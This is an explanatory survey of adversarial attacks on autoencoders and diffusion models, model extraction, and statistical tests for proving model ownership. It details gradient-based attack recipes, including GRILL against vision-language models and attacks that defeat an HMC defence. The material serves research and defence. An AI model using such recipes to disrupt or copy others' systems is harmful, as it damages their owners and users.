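# Attacks on Generative Models, Model Extraction and Proof of Model Ownership

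## What can be attacked, copied or owned in a generative model?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as text, images or video, and produces new ones that resemble them. Building one takes a great deal of data, computing and expert labour. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify large language models, cites a reported cost of more than 100 million dollars for training GPT-4. An outsider may try to make such a model fail, try to copy it, or dispute who owns it. How well each attempt succeeds depends on what happens between the model's input and its output, where most generative models work on a compact internal representation of what they are about to produce. The space of all such representations is the model's latent space.

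### Where the latent space lies

The autoencoder has the simplest design. An encoder compresses an input $x$, say an image, into a short list of numbers $z = f_{enc}(x)$, and a decoder turns that list back into an image $\hat{x} = f_{dec}(z)$. Training adjusts both networks until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The possible values of $z$ make up the latent space. A plain autoencoder generates badly because a $z$ picked at random from this space usually decodes to nonsense (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). The variational autoencoder (VAE) fixes this. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, the model samples $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and a penalty during training keeps the resulting distribution close to a standard bell curve. Anyone can then draw $z$ from that bell curve and decode it into a new image.

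A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. A generator $G$ maps random noise $z$ straight to a sample $G(z)$, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other on one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator improves at telling real samples from generated ones, and the generator improves at producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Here the latent space is the space of noise vectors $z$, and generating samples requires only the generator $G$.

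Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many small steps. Doing so on pixels is expensive, which is why Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work into the latent space of an autoencoder. If the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few numbers in each. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to this latent image and teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise, by minimising

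$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the latent image after $t$ steps of noise and $\tau(y)$ is an encoded version of the text prompt $y$. To make a picture, the model begins with a random latent grid and denoises it step by step in accordance with the prompt. The decoder then converts the result to pixels in a single pass. When a user wants to edit an existing photograph, the photograph goes through the encoder first, and this gives an attacker a way in.

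A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The model converts tokens into vectors, passes them through many layers, and turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate the latent space in the intermediate vectors, called hidden states, so a sentence traces a path through it. They also warn against treating this space like the latent space of an image generator. Training for reconstruction gives an image model a fairly smooth space, where points between two images decode to plausible intermediates, while next-token prediction puts no explicit constraint on the geometry. The input matters just as much to an attacker, because pixels can be changed almost continuously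 while words can only be changed in discrete steps.

### Gradients and access

A gradient lists how fast a quantity $L$ changes when each number in a network's weights or input rises slightly. Training computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to increase $L$. A small change to the input that makes the model fail in this way is called an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation budget limits the size of the change, for images often by limiting the change to each pixel.

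The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as descent on the negative loss, which comes to the same thing:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 120/255 and a budget of 8/255, so it must stay between 112/255 and 128/255. Two upward steps of 3/255 bring it to 126/255. If the gradient there is +0.004, the formula uses only the plus sign, and the next step takes the pixel to 129/255, which the projection reduces to 128/255. The formula ignores the gradient's size because the budget limits each pixel separately, so a small step is most effective when it moves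 every pixel by the full amount in whichever direction helps the attack.

Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients alone will do much better. Their networks were image classifiers, so applying the conjecture to generative models is an extrapolation.

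Attacks on generative models differ in their choice of $L$. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other only the latent codes of pictures, which a shared VAE encodes and decodes. An attacker with a copy of that VAE picks a target image, computes its code, and perturbs a picture of a kitten until its code is close to the target's. The attacker chooses each step using the latent gradient, the derivative of the change in the code with respect to the pixels. The sender still sees a kitten, but the receiver's decoder produces the target, perhaps a request to pay money into the attacker's account. An attacker who only wants to do damage can drop the target and push the code as far as possible from its original value. This works especially well because autoencoders are often ill-conditioned, meaning that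 some tiny changes in input cause very large changes in output.

All this presupposes white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box access more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. Black-box access allows only queries and answers. An attacker can then estimate gradients from many queries, or compute a perturbation on another model that may also work on the target. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attack kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% when the perturbations came from another model.

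### Disrupting, copying and disputing

Someone who disrupts a model tries to make it produce wrong or useless output, which NIST classes as a violation of integrity. Copying a model is called model extraction. The attacker queries the model and uses its answers either to train a working copy, called a surrogate model, or to calculate some of the hidden parameters. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, whether or not it is done with permission, and in a distillation campaign a competitor collects these outputs in bulk. NIST classes extraction under privacy because a model's weights and architecture are confidential. An ownership dispute fits neither category well, because the dishonest party is trying to mislead a judge, either by denying that a stolen model is a copy or by claiming a model that someone else trained.

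These aims are linked. NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward further attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights and architecture can use white-box methods. Extraction also makes proof of ownership necessary. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that theft is hard to prevent, so reliable detection has to serve as the deterrent. If the thief took an exact copy, comparing weights would prove it, but only if the suspect model's weights were visible. A surrogate has its own weights and perhaps a different architecture, and it usually sits behind a query interface, so the owner has to rely on its behaviour as evidence. Open-weight models do not need to be extracted, and disputes over them concern the licence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues,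 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose terms require products that use its models to display the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3".

Owners can also use gradients to test whether another model was derived from theirs. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a multiple-choice question. The owner uses the gradients of its own language model to find a string of tokens that, placed before the question, changes the answer to a letter the model would otherwise hardly ever choose. Since tokens are discrete, the search tries out replacements one token at a time instead of adjusting values slightly. Models derived from the owner's tend to switch to the same letter, and independently trained models do so less often. However, the strongest perturbations also changed the answers of more independent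 models, so Wu and colleagues stop the search early to avoid producing false evidence of copying.

### Ownership of a model and provenance of an output

Proof of ownership concerns a model, while provenance of an output concerns whether an AI made a particular text or image and, if so, which one. Kuditipudi and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who trains an open-weight language model, and Bob, who may be using it. Alice can test whether Bob's model derives from hers if she can query his chat service. If she has only the posts of a social media account, she can test whether her model generated them, but she has less evidence because she can't produce as much text as she likes by querying the model.

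Labelling laws deal with outputs, and the survey by Liu and colleagues lists such requirements in China, the European Union and the United States. A common tool is the text watermark, which biases the choice of words according to a secret key so that a detector can later find the bias. Wu and colleagues point out that this identifies generated text but does not show whether a suspect service runs on somebody's protected model. It is also of little use against a thief who holds the weights, because he can generate text with his own software and omit the watermarking step. Text can still sometimes be used to identify the model that produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues could link a text to a model from as little as a few hundred tokens by comparing the model with versions of it that they had retrained on reshuffled data.

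Evidence about the model itself comes from a watermark or a fingerprint. A model watermark is a secret signal that the owner deliberately embeds, for instance by training the model to give an odd fixed reply to a secret prompt. A model fingerprint is an identifying trait that the model acquires through ordinary training. Researchers use the words loosely. The same survey found the secret prompt and reply called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another, though both are watermarks by these definitions. The distinction matters because owners must embed a watermark before the model leaves their control, but can still look for a fingerprint after a leak. However, a watermark can depend on a secret key, while comparing fingerprints gives a degree of similarity that someone has to interpret.

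### What an ownership test must deliver

An ownership test has a true positive rate, the share of real copies it flags, and a false positive rate, the probability that it flags an independently trained model as a copy. A high true positive rate alone doesn't show that a test works, because a test that flags every model also catches every copy. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, five of them copies, with a test that catches all five and has a false positive rate of 1%. The test also flags about ten independently trained models, so about two-thirds of the models it flags are not copies.

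Whether a model is judged to be a stolen copy depends heavily on the score threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a judge who sets it at the highest score that any known independently trained model reached, which leaves a real chance that another such model will score higher and be wrongly judged a copy. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among known extracted copies protects against false accusations better, but a thief can then get below it by slightly altering the stolen model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider the average score across both groups the most sensible threshold in practice.

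Knowing the false positive rate requires knowing how independent models score, which similarity alone does not establish. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. Their test instead uses the random order in which Alice shuffled her training data. Language models memorize late examples better than early ones, so a derivative of Alice's model should give higher probability to the examples she used late. If Bob's model is independent of hers, her order is no more likely to fit it best than any other shuffle. Alice can compare the true order with 99 random reshuffles. With an independent model, the true order ranks first only once in a hundred times, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.01. If she accuses only at p-values of 0.01 or less, her false positive rate is at most 1%. *Independence Tests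 for Language Models* (2025) derives p-values from the weights of two models, but reports the similarity of their outputs only as a raw score because the same procedure yields no meaningful p-value for it.

Where no such shuffle is available, the owner can count matches. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) the owner trains a model to produce private patterns of meaning, sends $M$ queries to the suspect, and counts the answers $S$ that contain one of the patterns. If an innocent model matches with probability at most $p_0$ per answer, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent outcomes strays above its average, keeps the false positive rate below $\alpha$ when the owner requires

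$$S \ge M p_0 + \sqrt{\tfrac{M}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha}}$$

With 200 queries, $p_0$ of 5% and $\alpha$ of 0.1%, the owner needs 37 matches, while an innocent model would average at most ten. This guarantee is weaker than Alice's because $p_0$ is an upper estimate from control models without the patterns, and it may be too low for a suspect that differs from all of them.

The evidence must also convince a third party. In the procedure of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the accuser gives a judge a set of queries with the expected answers and a timestamped cryptographic commitment, a record that nobody can alter afterwards. The judge runs the queries on both models and checks that the accuser's record is older than any the suspect can produce. The procedure has to withstand a dishonest accuser as well as a dishonest suspect. An accuser could pick queries that every model will match, and a false positive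 rate measured on honestly chosen queries does not account for this.

Few owners want to reveal their weights to prove ownership. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the owner could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a fingerprint comes from the model without disclosing the model, or a hash that is similar for similar fingerprints. A trusted body could also hold the fingerprints in escrow and compare them in a dispute. The secret prompts of Wu and colleagues work only while the suspect's provider does not know them, and a provider who sees them in one hearing can block them before the next. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore ask for tests that remain valid when everyone knows how they work and that require no change to the model. Their own test meets both requirements if Alice has kept a record of the order in which she trained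 on her data.

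## How do gradients through the latent space break an autoencoder?

### The first attacks

Two groups published attacks on autoencoders at about the same time. One was Kos and colleagues, whose sender and receiver of latent codes can also be separated by time: if a surveillance system stores its video as latent codes, whoever analyses the footage later may see what an attacker chose. The attacker looks for an image $x^*$ that minimises

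$$\lambda\,\|x - x^*\| + L(x^*)$$

The first part keeps $x^*$ close to the original picture $x$, and $L$ measures how far the attack is from its goal. Kos and colleagues tried three versions of $L$.

In the classifier attack, the attacker trains a small classifier on the latent codes and perturbs the image until the classifier assigns the image's code to the wrong class. The VAE-loss attack compares the reconstruction of the perturbed image $x^*$ with the reconstruction of a target image, so its gradient passes back through the decoder and then the encoder. The latent attack compares only the codes of the two images, so its gradient passes through the encoder alone.

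On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifier attack fooled the classifier every time, but the decoder often produced something other than the intended digit. The classifier sometimes gave confident labels to codes unlike any in its training data. The latent and VAE-loss attacks worked about equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the aim was to make 100 pictures decode as a zero. About 85 of the latent attack's reconstructions were convincing zeros, against about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. The latent attack's perturbations on SVHN were somewhat larger on average (2.80 against 2.36 in Euclidean distance), which may explain part of the difference. On photographs of faces, the VAE-loss attack did slightly better. It was also the slowest, because the decoder has to run at every step. It took 895 seconds for 1,000 SVHN examples, compared with 274 for the classifier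 attack and 242 for the latent attack.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, also matched latent codes. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the bell curves that the encoder gives for the two images. When they attacked the output directly, they only managed to blur it. Kos and colleagues suspected that this direct attack was much the same as their own VAE-loss attack, which had worked well on other data.

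Tabacof and colleagues then varied the penalty on distortion over 100 settings for each of 25 pairs of images. Each gain in resemblance to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. They had hoped to find a point at which a small extra change would suddenly flip the reconstruction, but they did not. Classifiers seem more fragile partly because their last step turns raw scores into probabilities, so a proportional change in score becomes an abrupt change in probability. Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much harder to attack than classifiers. But a weak attack would also make autoencoders seem hard to attack, and later work found a reason such attacks may be weak.

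### How ill-conditioned layers hide a weakness

Without a target image, an attacker with a perturbation budget $c$ can maximise the change in the output or the change in the latent code:

$$\Delta_{out}(x_a) = \Delta\big(f_{dec}(f_{enc}(x_a)),\, f_{dec}(f_{enc}(x))\big), \qquad \Delta_{lat}(x_a) = \Delta\big(f_{enc}(x_a),\, f_{enc}(x)\big)$$

Here $x_a$ is the perturbed image, which must stay within distance $c$ of $x$, and $\Delta$ is a distance measure. The latent-space attack takes less computation than the output-space attack, but it optimizes a proxy for the attacker's goal rather than the goal itself.

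The trouble with the output-space attack lies in how its gradient reaches the input. The Jacobian of a network is the matrix that records how fast each output number changes with each input number. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder is the product $J_{dec}J_{enc}$. If $\Delta$ is the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient of the output-space attack is

$$\nabla \Delta_{out} = 2\, J_{enc}^{\top} J_{dec}^{\top}\,(\hat{x}_a - \hat{x})$$

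where $\hat{x}_a$ and $\hat{x}$ are the two reconstructions. Every matrix stretches or shrinks certain perpendicular directions by fixed factors, its singular values, and the same factors apply when a gradient travels backwards. A part of the gradient that meets a singular value of 0.001 comes out a thousand times smaller, and several such layers in a row multiply the loss. A matrix is ill-conditioned when its largest singular value is many times its smallest.

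Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that near-zero singular values make autoencoders look more robust than they are. Large singular values make an autoencoder vulnerable by amplifying small perturbations. Near-zero ones shrink the gradients that an attack relies on, so it finds only a weak perturbation, and the tester mistakes the modest damage for robustness. Autoencoders are especially prone to this problem because an encoder that compresses many numbers into few must ignore some directions of change in its input, and training can push more singular values towards zero.

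### Restoring the gradient

Suppose first that only the decoder is ill-conditioned. For this case Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues propose Latent Gradient Restoration (LGR), which maximises the product of the two distortions. The product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

$$L = \Delta_{lat}\,\Delta_{out}, \qquad \nabla L = \Delta_{lat}\,\nabla\Delta_{out} + \Delta_{out}\,\nabla\Delta_{lat}$$

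The first term shrinks when the decoder blocks the gradient. The second term weights the latent gradient, which does not pass through the decoder, by the damage done so far.

Suppose an encoder passes two numbers through unchanged, and a linear decoder multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0.001. If the perturbation has so far moved both numbers by 0.1, the squared Euclidean distortion is 0.02 in the latent space and almost exactly 0.04 in the output.

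| Quantity | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Output gradient $\nabla\Delta_{out}$ | 0.8 | 0.0000002 |
| Latent gradient $\nabla\Delta_{lat}$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First LGR term, $0.02 \times \nabla\Delta_{out}$ | 0.016 | 0.000000004 |
| Second LGR term, $0.04 \times \nabla\Delta_{lat}$ | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| LGR gradient | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The output-space attack favours the first number over the second by four million to one, and LGR reduces this to three to one. In this linear example, the attacker gains nothing from the change, because moving the second number by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.0001 from any starting point. A real decoder is nonlinear, so its Jacobian varies, and a latent direction that does almost nothing at the starting point may lead to a region where the decoder reacts strongly. LGR helps only if the budget is large enough to reach such a region.

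The weighting has a weakness of its own. If the perturbation has moved only the second number, again by 0.1, the output distortion is 0.00000001. The latent gradient is still 0.2, but multiplied by that distortion it shrinks to 0.000000002, exactly as small as the first term. So the second term survives a blocked decoder only if the attack has already done some damage. How much this matters depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient ascent would barely move. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a factor common to both terms largely cancels and mainly the direction counts. Dividing by $L$ gives that direction:

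$$\frac{\nabla L}{L} = \frac{\nabla\Delta_{lat}}{\Delta_{lat}} + \frac{\nabla\Delta_{out}}{\Delta_{out}}$$

A small output distortion therefore shifts the balance back towards the output gradient, and Adam does not correct for that. Adam does compensate for gradients that are small everywhere, which complicates the original diagnosis. An imbalance between directions should hurt an attack that uses Adam more than small gradients do.

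In practice the encoder has ill-conditioned layers too. The extension for this case, called GRILL, treats an autoencoder of $n$ layers as $n-1$ different encoder–decoder pairs, one for each place where the network can be cut in two. Let $\delta_k$ be the distortion after layer $k$. Every cut leads to the same final output, so all pairs share one output distortion $\delta^*$, and the sum of their product losses simplifies to

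$$L_{GRILL} = \delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k, \qquad \nabla L_{GRILL} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^*\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \nabla\delta_k$$

If layer 12 of 20 blocks the gradient, the attack still gets gradients from the distortions after layers 1 to 11, since those gradients pass back only through earlier layers. Dropping the factor $\delta^*$ leaves a plain sum of layer distortions. This simpler attack did less damage on both models on which Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tried it, so the weighting seems to help overall despite its weakness at the start.

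### What the stronger attack found

In the main experiments, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues computed universal perturbations, each designed to work on every image, for five autoencoders using three distance measures. They scored each attack by the output distortion it caused over 2,000 images. They also estimated how ill-conditioned each model was from the singular values of its individual weight matrices, which are commonly used in place of the Jacobian.

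| Autoencoder | Images | Ill-conditioning | GRILL's gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a VAE with many levels of latent variables | Faces | Severe, in many layers | 38–57% |
| DiffAE, which decodes by diffusion | Faces | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 14–16% |
| TC-VAE, trained to keep latent variables independent | Faces | Mild | Up to 13% |
| β-VAE, with a heavier penalty on the latent distribution | Faces | Mild | Little |
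| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | Everyday photographs | Mild | Little |

The pattern mostly fits the explanation, since GRILL's gain is largest where near-zero singular values are most widespread. TC-VAE fits less well, and its gain suggests that GRILL also helps for another reason. The gradients also support the explanation, as they clustered around zero under the baseline attacks on NVAE and DiffAE and spread out under GRILL. On NVAE, the damage also grew as the attack used more of the possible cuts.

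GRILL's two largest gains, on NVAE and DiffAE, come from a narrower comparison than the others. Decoding in these models takes a lot of computation, so GRILL was compared only with the latent-space attack, and both ran on the encoder alone. How GRILL compares with a full output-space attack on these models remains open. Its advantage over the latent-space attack does not come from more computation, since each step takes the same amount in both attacks.

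The 2026 revision adds preliminary tests on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two models that answer questions about images. Both have many ill-conditioned layers. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues treated the hidden states as the latent space and the next-token scores as the output, then perturbed pictures and asked the models what the pictures showed. On 300 pictures, Gemma 3's answers kept less of their original meaning under GRILL than under any of five earlier attacks. For Qwen 2.5, the revision gives only selected examples because a full evaluation would have required too many resources. The examples all use very small perturbation budgets, and at larger budgets the older attacks did comparable damage.

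### Correcting the latent code after an attack

A defender can repair the latent code before decoding it, without changing the autoencoder. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, hypothesise that an attack moves the code to a value that is improbable for that picture under the model. The decoder and the prior (the bell curve from which codes come) together define the posterior, which is the distribution of codes $z$ given a picture. The encoder only approximates the posterior, and the attack exploits the errors in that approximation. The defence therefore starts from the encoder's output and uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to search for a more probable code.

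HMC treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape with height

$$U(z) = -\ln p(x_a \mid z) - \ln p(z)$$

so that probable codes lie in the valleys. Each round gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few small steps using the gradient of $U$, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the ball visit each region in proportion to its probability. After several hundred rounds or more, the decoder receives the final position. The defender has only the attacked picture $x_a$ to work with, but $x_a$ still looks like the original, so a code that explains one should explain the other fairly well.

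Kuzina and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the corrected codes and the codes the encoder would give for the clean picture. The bound has three parts. One shrinks as HMC runs longer. Another is the encoder's ordinary approximation error, which is unrelated to the attack. The last shrinks with the perturbation, but the proof covers only the limit of very small perturbations and gives no value for perturbations of a realistic size.

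In experiments, the correction made attacked reconstructions more like clean ones. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2 per pixel, their similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. On a coloured version of MNIST it rose from 0.19 to 0.90, but on pictures of clothing only from 0.47 to 0.54. On unattacked inputs, reconstruction error improved, but the accuracy of a classifier that reads the latent codes fell from 100% to 42% on the coloured digits once HMC had altered the codes. Kuzina and colleagues' claim that performance on unattacked inputs does not suffer therefore holds for reconstruction error but not for this classifier. The defence is also slow, and for NVAE on faces, 1,000 rounds raised the time per picture from 0.43 to 63 seconds.

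These results assume that the attacker does not know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about it and computes gradients through the HMC rounds. The random pushes send the code along a different path each time, which makes the gradient noisy. The attack failed at small budgets. At large budgets it succeeded, but it hardly fooled the model, because it turned a 4 into something that looked like a 0 or a 9. They acknowledge that they used only projected gradient attacks and that more sophisticated attacks exist.

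Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran GRILL, one of these attacks, against autoencoders with the HMC defence switched on and visible to the attacker. It caused up to 102% more distortion than the strongest baseline attack on NVAE, 78% more on β-VAE, 35% more on TC-VAE and 15% more on DiffAE, with no gain on MAE. The total damage was still lower than without the defence, so HMC does protect, but less than tests with the weaker attacks suggested.

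### Guarantees and robust training

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next, which is why some researchers look for guarantees. A VAE's output varies even for a fixed input, since the encoder adds noise, so a guarantee has to be about probabilities. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a model $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance $r$ of the original one. They show that this holds for every perturbation smaller than a margin $R$, where approximately

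$$R \ge \frac{\sigma_{min}\;\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\|J_{enc}\|}$$

Here $\sigma_{min}$ is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise, $q$ is the probability that an unperturbed picture decodes to within $r$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma_{min}$ of 0.1, $q$ of 84% (one standard deviation) and a Jacobian of size 0.5, the margin is at least about 0.2. The margin grows with the encoder's noise and shrinks as the encoder becomes more sensitive.

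This helps explain why β-VAEs often resist attack. Raising β, the weight on the penalty that keeps codes close to the standard bell curve, increases the encoder's noise and shrinks its Jacobian. If β is too large, the noise obscures the information about the picture and reconstruction fails even without an attack. The benefit also varies by dataset. When Kuzina and colleagues picked the most robust of three β values, the β-VAE beat the plain VAE on MNIST but did worse on pictures of clothing.

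The formula also relies on the Jacobian at a single picture, and is exact only where the encoder behaves like a linear function. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, remove this limitation by restricting the networks everywhere. A network has Lipschitz constant $M$ if its output never changes by more than $M$ times the change in its input. Fix the noise vector $\sigma$, and let the decoder have constant $a$ and the encoder's mean constant $b$. The reconstruction then stays within $r$ with probability at least $p$, for any picture and any perturbation smaller than

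$$R = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-p)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

All these quantities can be chosen before training. With $r = 8$, $p = 0.5$, a noise vector of length 0.1 and both constants at 5, the guaranteed margin is about 0.22. With both constants at 10, it falls to about 0.05. Both margins are small compared with the perturbations of size 3 that Barrett and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on MNIST. Measured margins were larger than the guaranteed ones, a gap they accept because the guarantee holds for every input. Their training method repeatedly adjusts each weight matrix so that its singular values approach 1. As a side effect, this removes the near-zero values that can hide a weakness from an attacker.

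This kind of robustness reduces reconstruction quality. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Smaller constants made reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the model no more robust than an ordinary VAE. They worked with small networks and simple images.

For large models, adversarial training is the practical alternative, though it offers no guarantee. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Each training step first finds the perturbation of at most 8/255 that most spoils the reconstruction, then adjusts the encoder so that the perturbed picture decodes to the clean one. A second penalty, the originality loss, keeps the codes of clean pictures near their old values, because the diffusion model was trained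 on those codes. The decoder stays fixed, and 5,000 steps on 100,000 images were enough.

Reconstructions of clean pictures improved on most measures. Lee and colleagues then edited pictures carrying perturbations from PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, three tools that image owners use to hinder AI editing or imitation. They compared these edits with edits of the unperturbed pictures using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when sets of images are more alike. The distance fell from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze. Weakening the originality loss made the encoder even more robust, but removing it nearly doubled the Fréchet distance between clean pictures and their reconstructions. The main experiments included no attack designed against the retrained encoder, so its resistance to an informed attacker is unknown.

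## Which part of an image diffusion model gives way under attack?

Owners who protect a picture with PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze act as attackers, adding a perturbation meant to make the model fail. To compute the perturbation, they have to decide which part of the model to disrupt. Lee and colleagues weakened all three tools by retraining only Stable Diffusion's encoder, which suggests that the tools work mainly through the encoder.

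### Two losses

To edit a picture, a latent diffusion model adds noise to the picture's code and then denoises it in accordance with the prompt. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, sort the existing attacks by two losses. The textural loss concerns the encoder alone. The owner picks a target image $y$ and moves the code of the picture $x$ towards the code of $y$ by maximising

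$$L_T(x) = -\|f_{enc}(x) - f_{enc}(y)\|^2$$

The semantic loss is the training loss of the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, which the owner maximises:

$$L_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, f_{enc}(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. In both cases the owner changes the pixels by projected gradient ascent within a perturbation budget.

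PhotoGuard, introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), uses the textural loss. It perturbs a photograph to move its code towards that of a plain grey image. In one example, Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The edit of the perturbed photograph had visible defects, but the men still wore wedding suits because the attack leaves the prompt's influence intact. Salman and colleagues therefore built a second version, the diffusion attack, which pushes the final output towards a target image. Its gradient has to pass back through the decoder and the repeated denoising steps. This did not fit into their graphics processor's 40 GB of memory, so they used only a few steps.

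Glaze, a tool for artists, also uses the textural loss. Its target is an image in another style, and extra terms make the perturbation smoother.

AdvDM uses the semantic loss. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) aim to make the model assign a low probability to a protected painting. They cannot compute that probability, so they raise the training loss instead, drawing a fresh noise level and noise sample at each step. The training loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-probability, so raising it does not guarantee a lower probability. The case for AdvDM therefore rests more on its experiments than on the derivation.

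*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) maximises a weighted sum, $\lambda L_T + L_S$, with a repeating pattern as the target image. Liang and Wu found that this combination protected pictures against a wider range of imitation methods.

### The case for the encoder

An attack on the semantic loss is meant to mislead the denoiser, but its gradient reaches the pixels through the encoder. Xue and colleagues argue that nearly all the damage occurs in the encoder. They first compared the largest change in the encoder's code with the largest change in the pixels, after putting both on a common scale. Under AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, the code changed much more than the pixels did, up to about ten times as much.

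They then decoded the perturbed codes without running the denoiser. The pictures had the same defects as the finished edits, such as AdvDM's garish colours or Mist's target pattern. The denoiser had evidently done little more than pass on damage already in the codes.

Xue and colleagues also tested the denoiser alone by perturbing the latent code directly, using the semantic loss and a budget nearly ten times the one for pixels. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well, and the edited images still resembled the original. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a similar small experiment with DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes an image generator on a few pictures of one subject. Fine-tuning directly on perturbed codes did far less harm than fine-tuning on perturbed images.

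If the denoiser contributes so little, an attacker can save the cost of differentiating it. By the chain rule, and up to a constant, the gradient of the semantic loss for one noise sample is

$$\nabla_x L_S \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top} (\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon) \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} (\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)$$

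The middle factor on the left is the denoiser's Jacobian. Xue and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, an idea from score distillation, which uses an image model to generate 3D objects. They run the denoiser forward once, subtract the true noise from its prediction, and send the difference back through the encoder as if it were the gradient at the code. This avoids storing the denoiser's intermediate results, which cut the time per image from about 65 to 30 seconds and the memory from about 16 to 8 GB. The attack damaged edits about as badly as it did with the full gradient.

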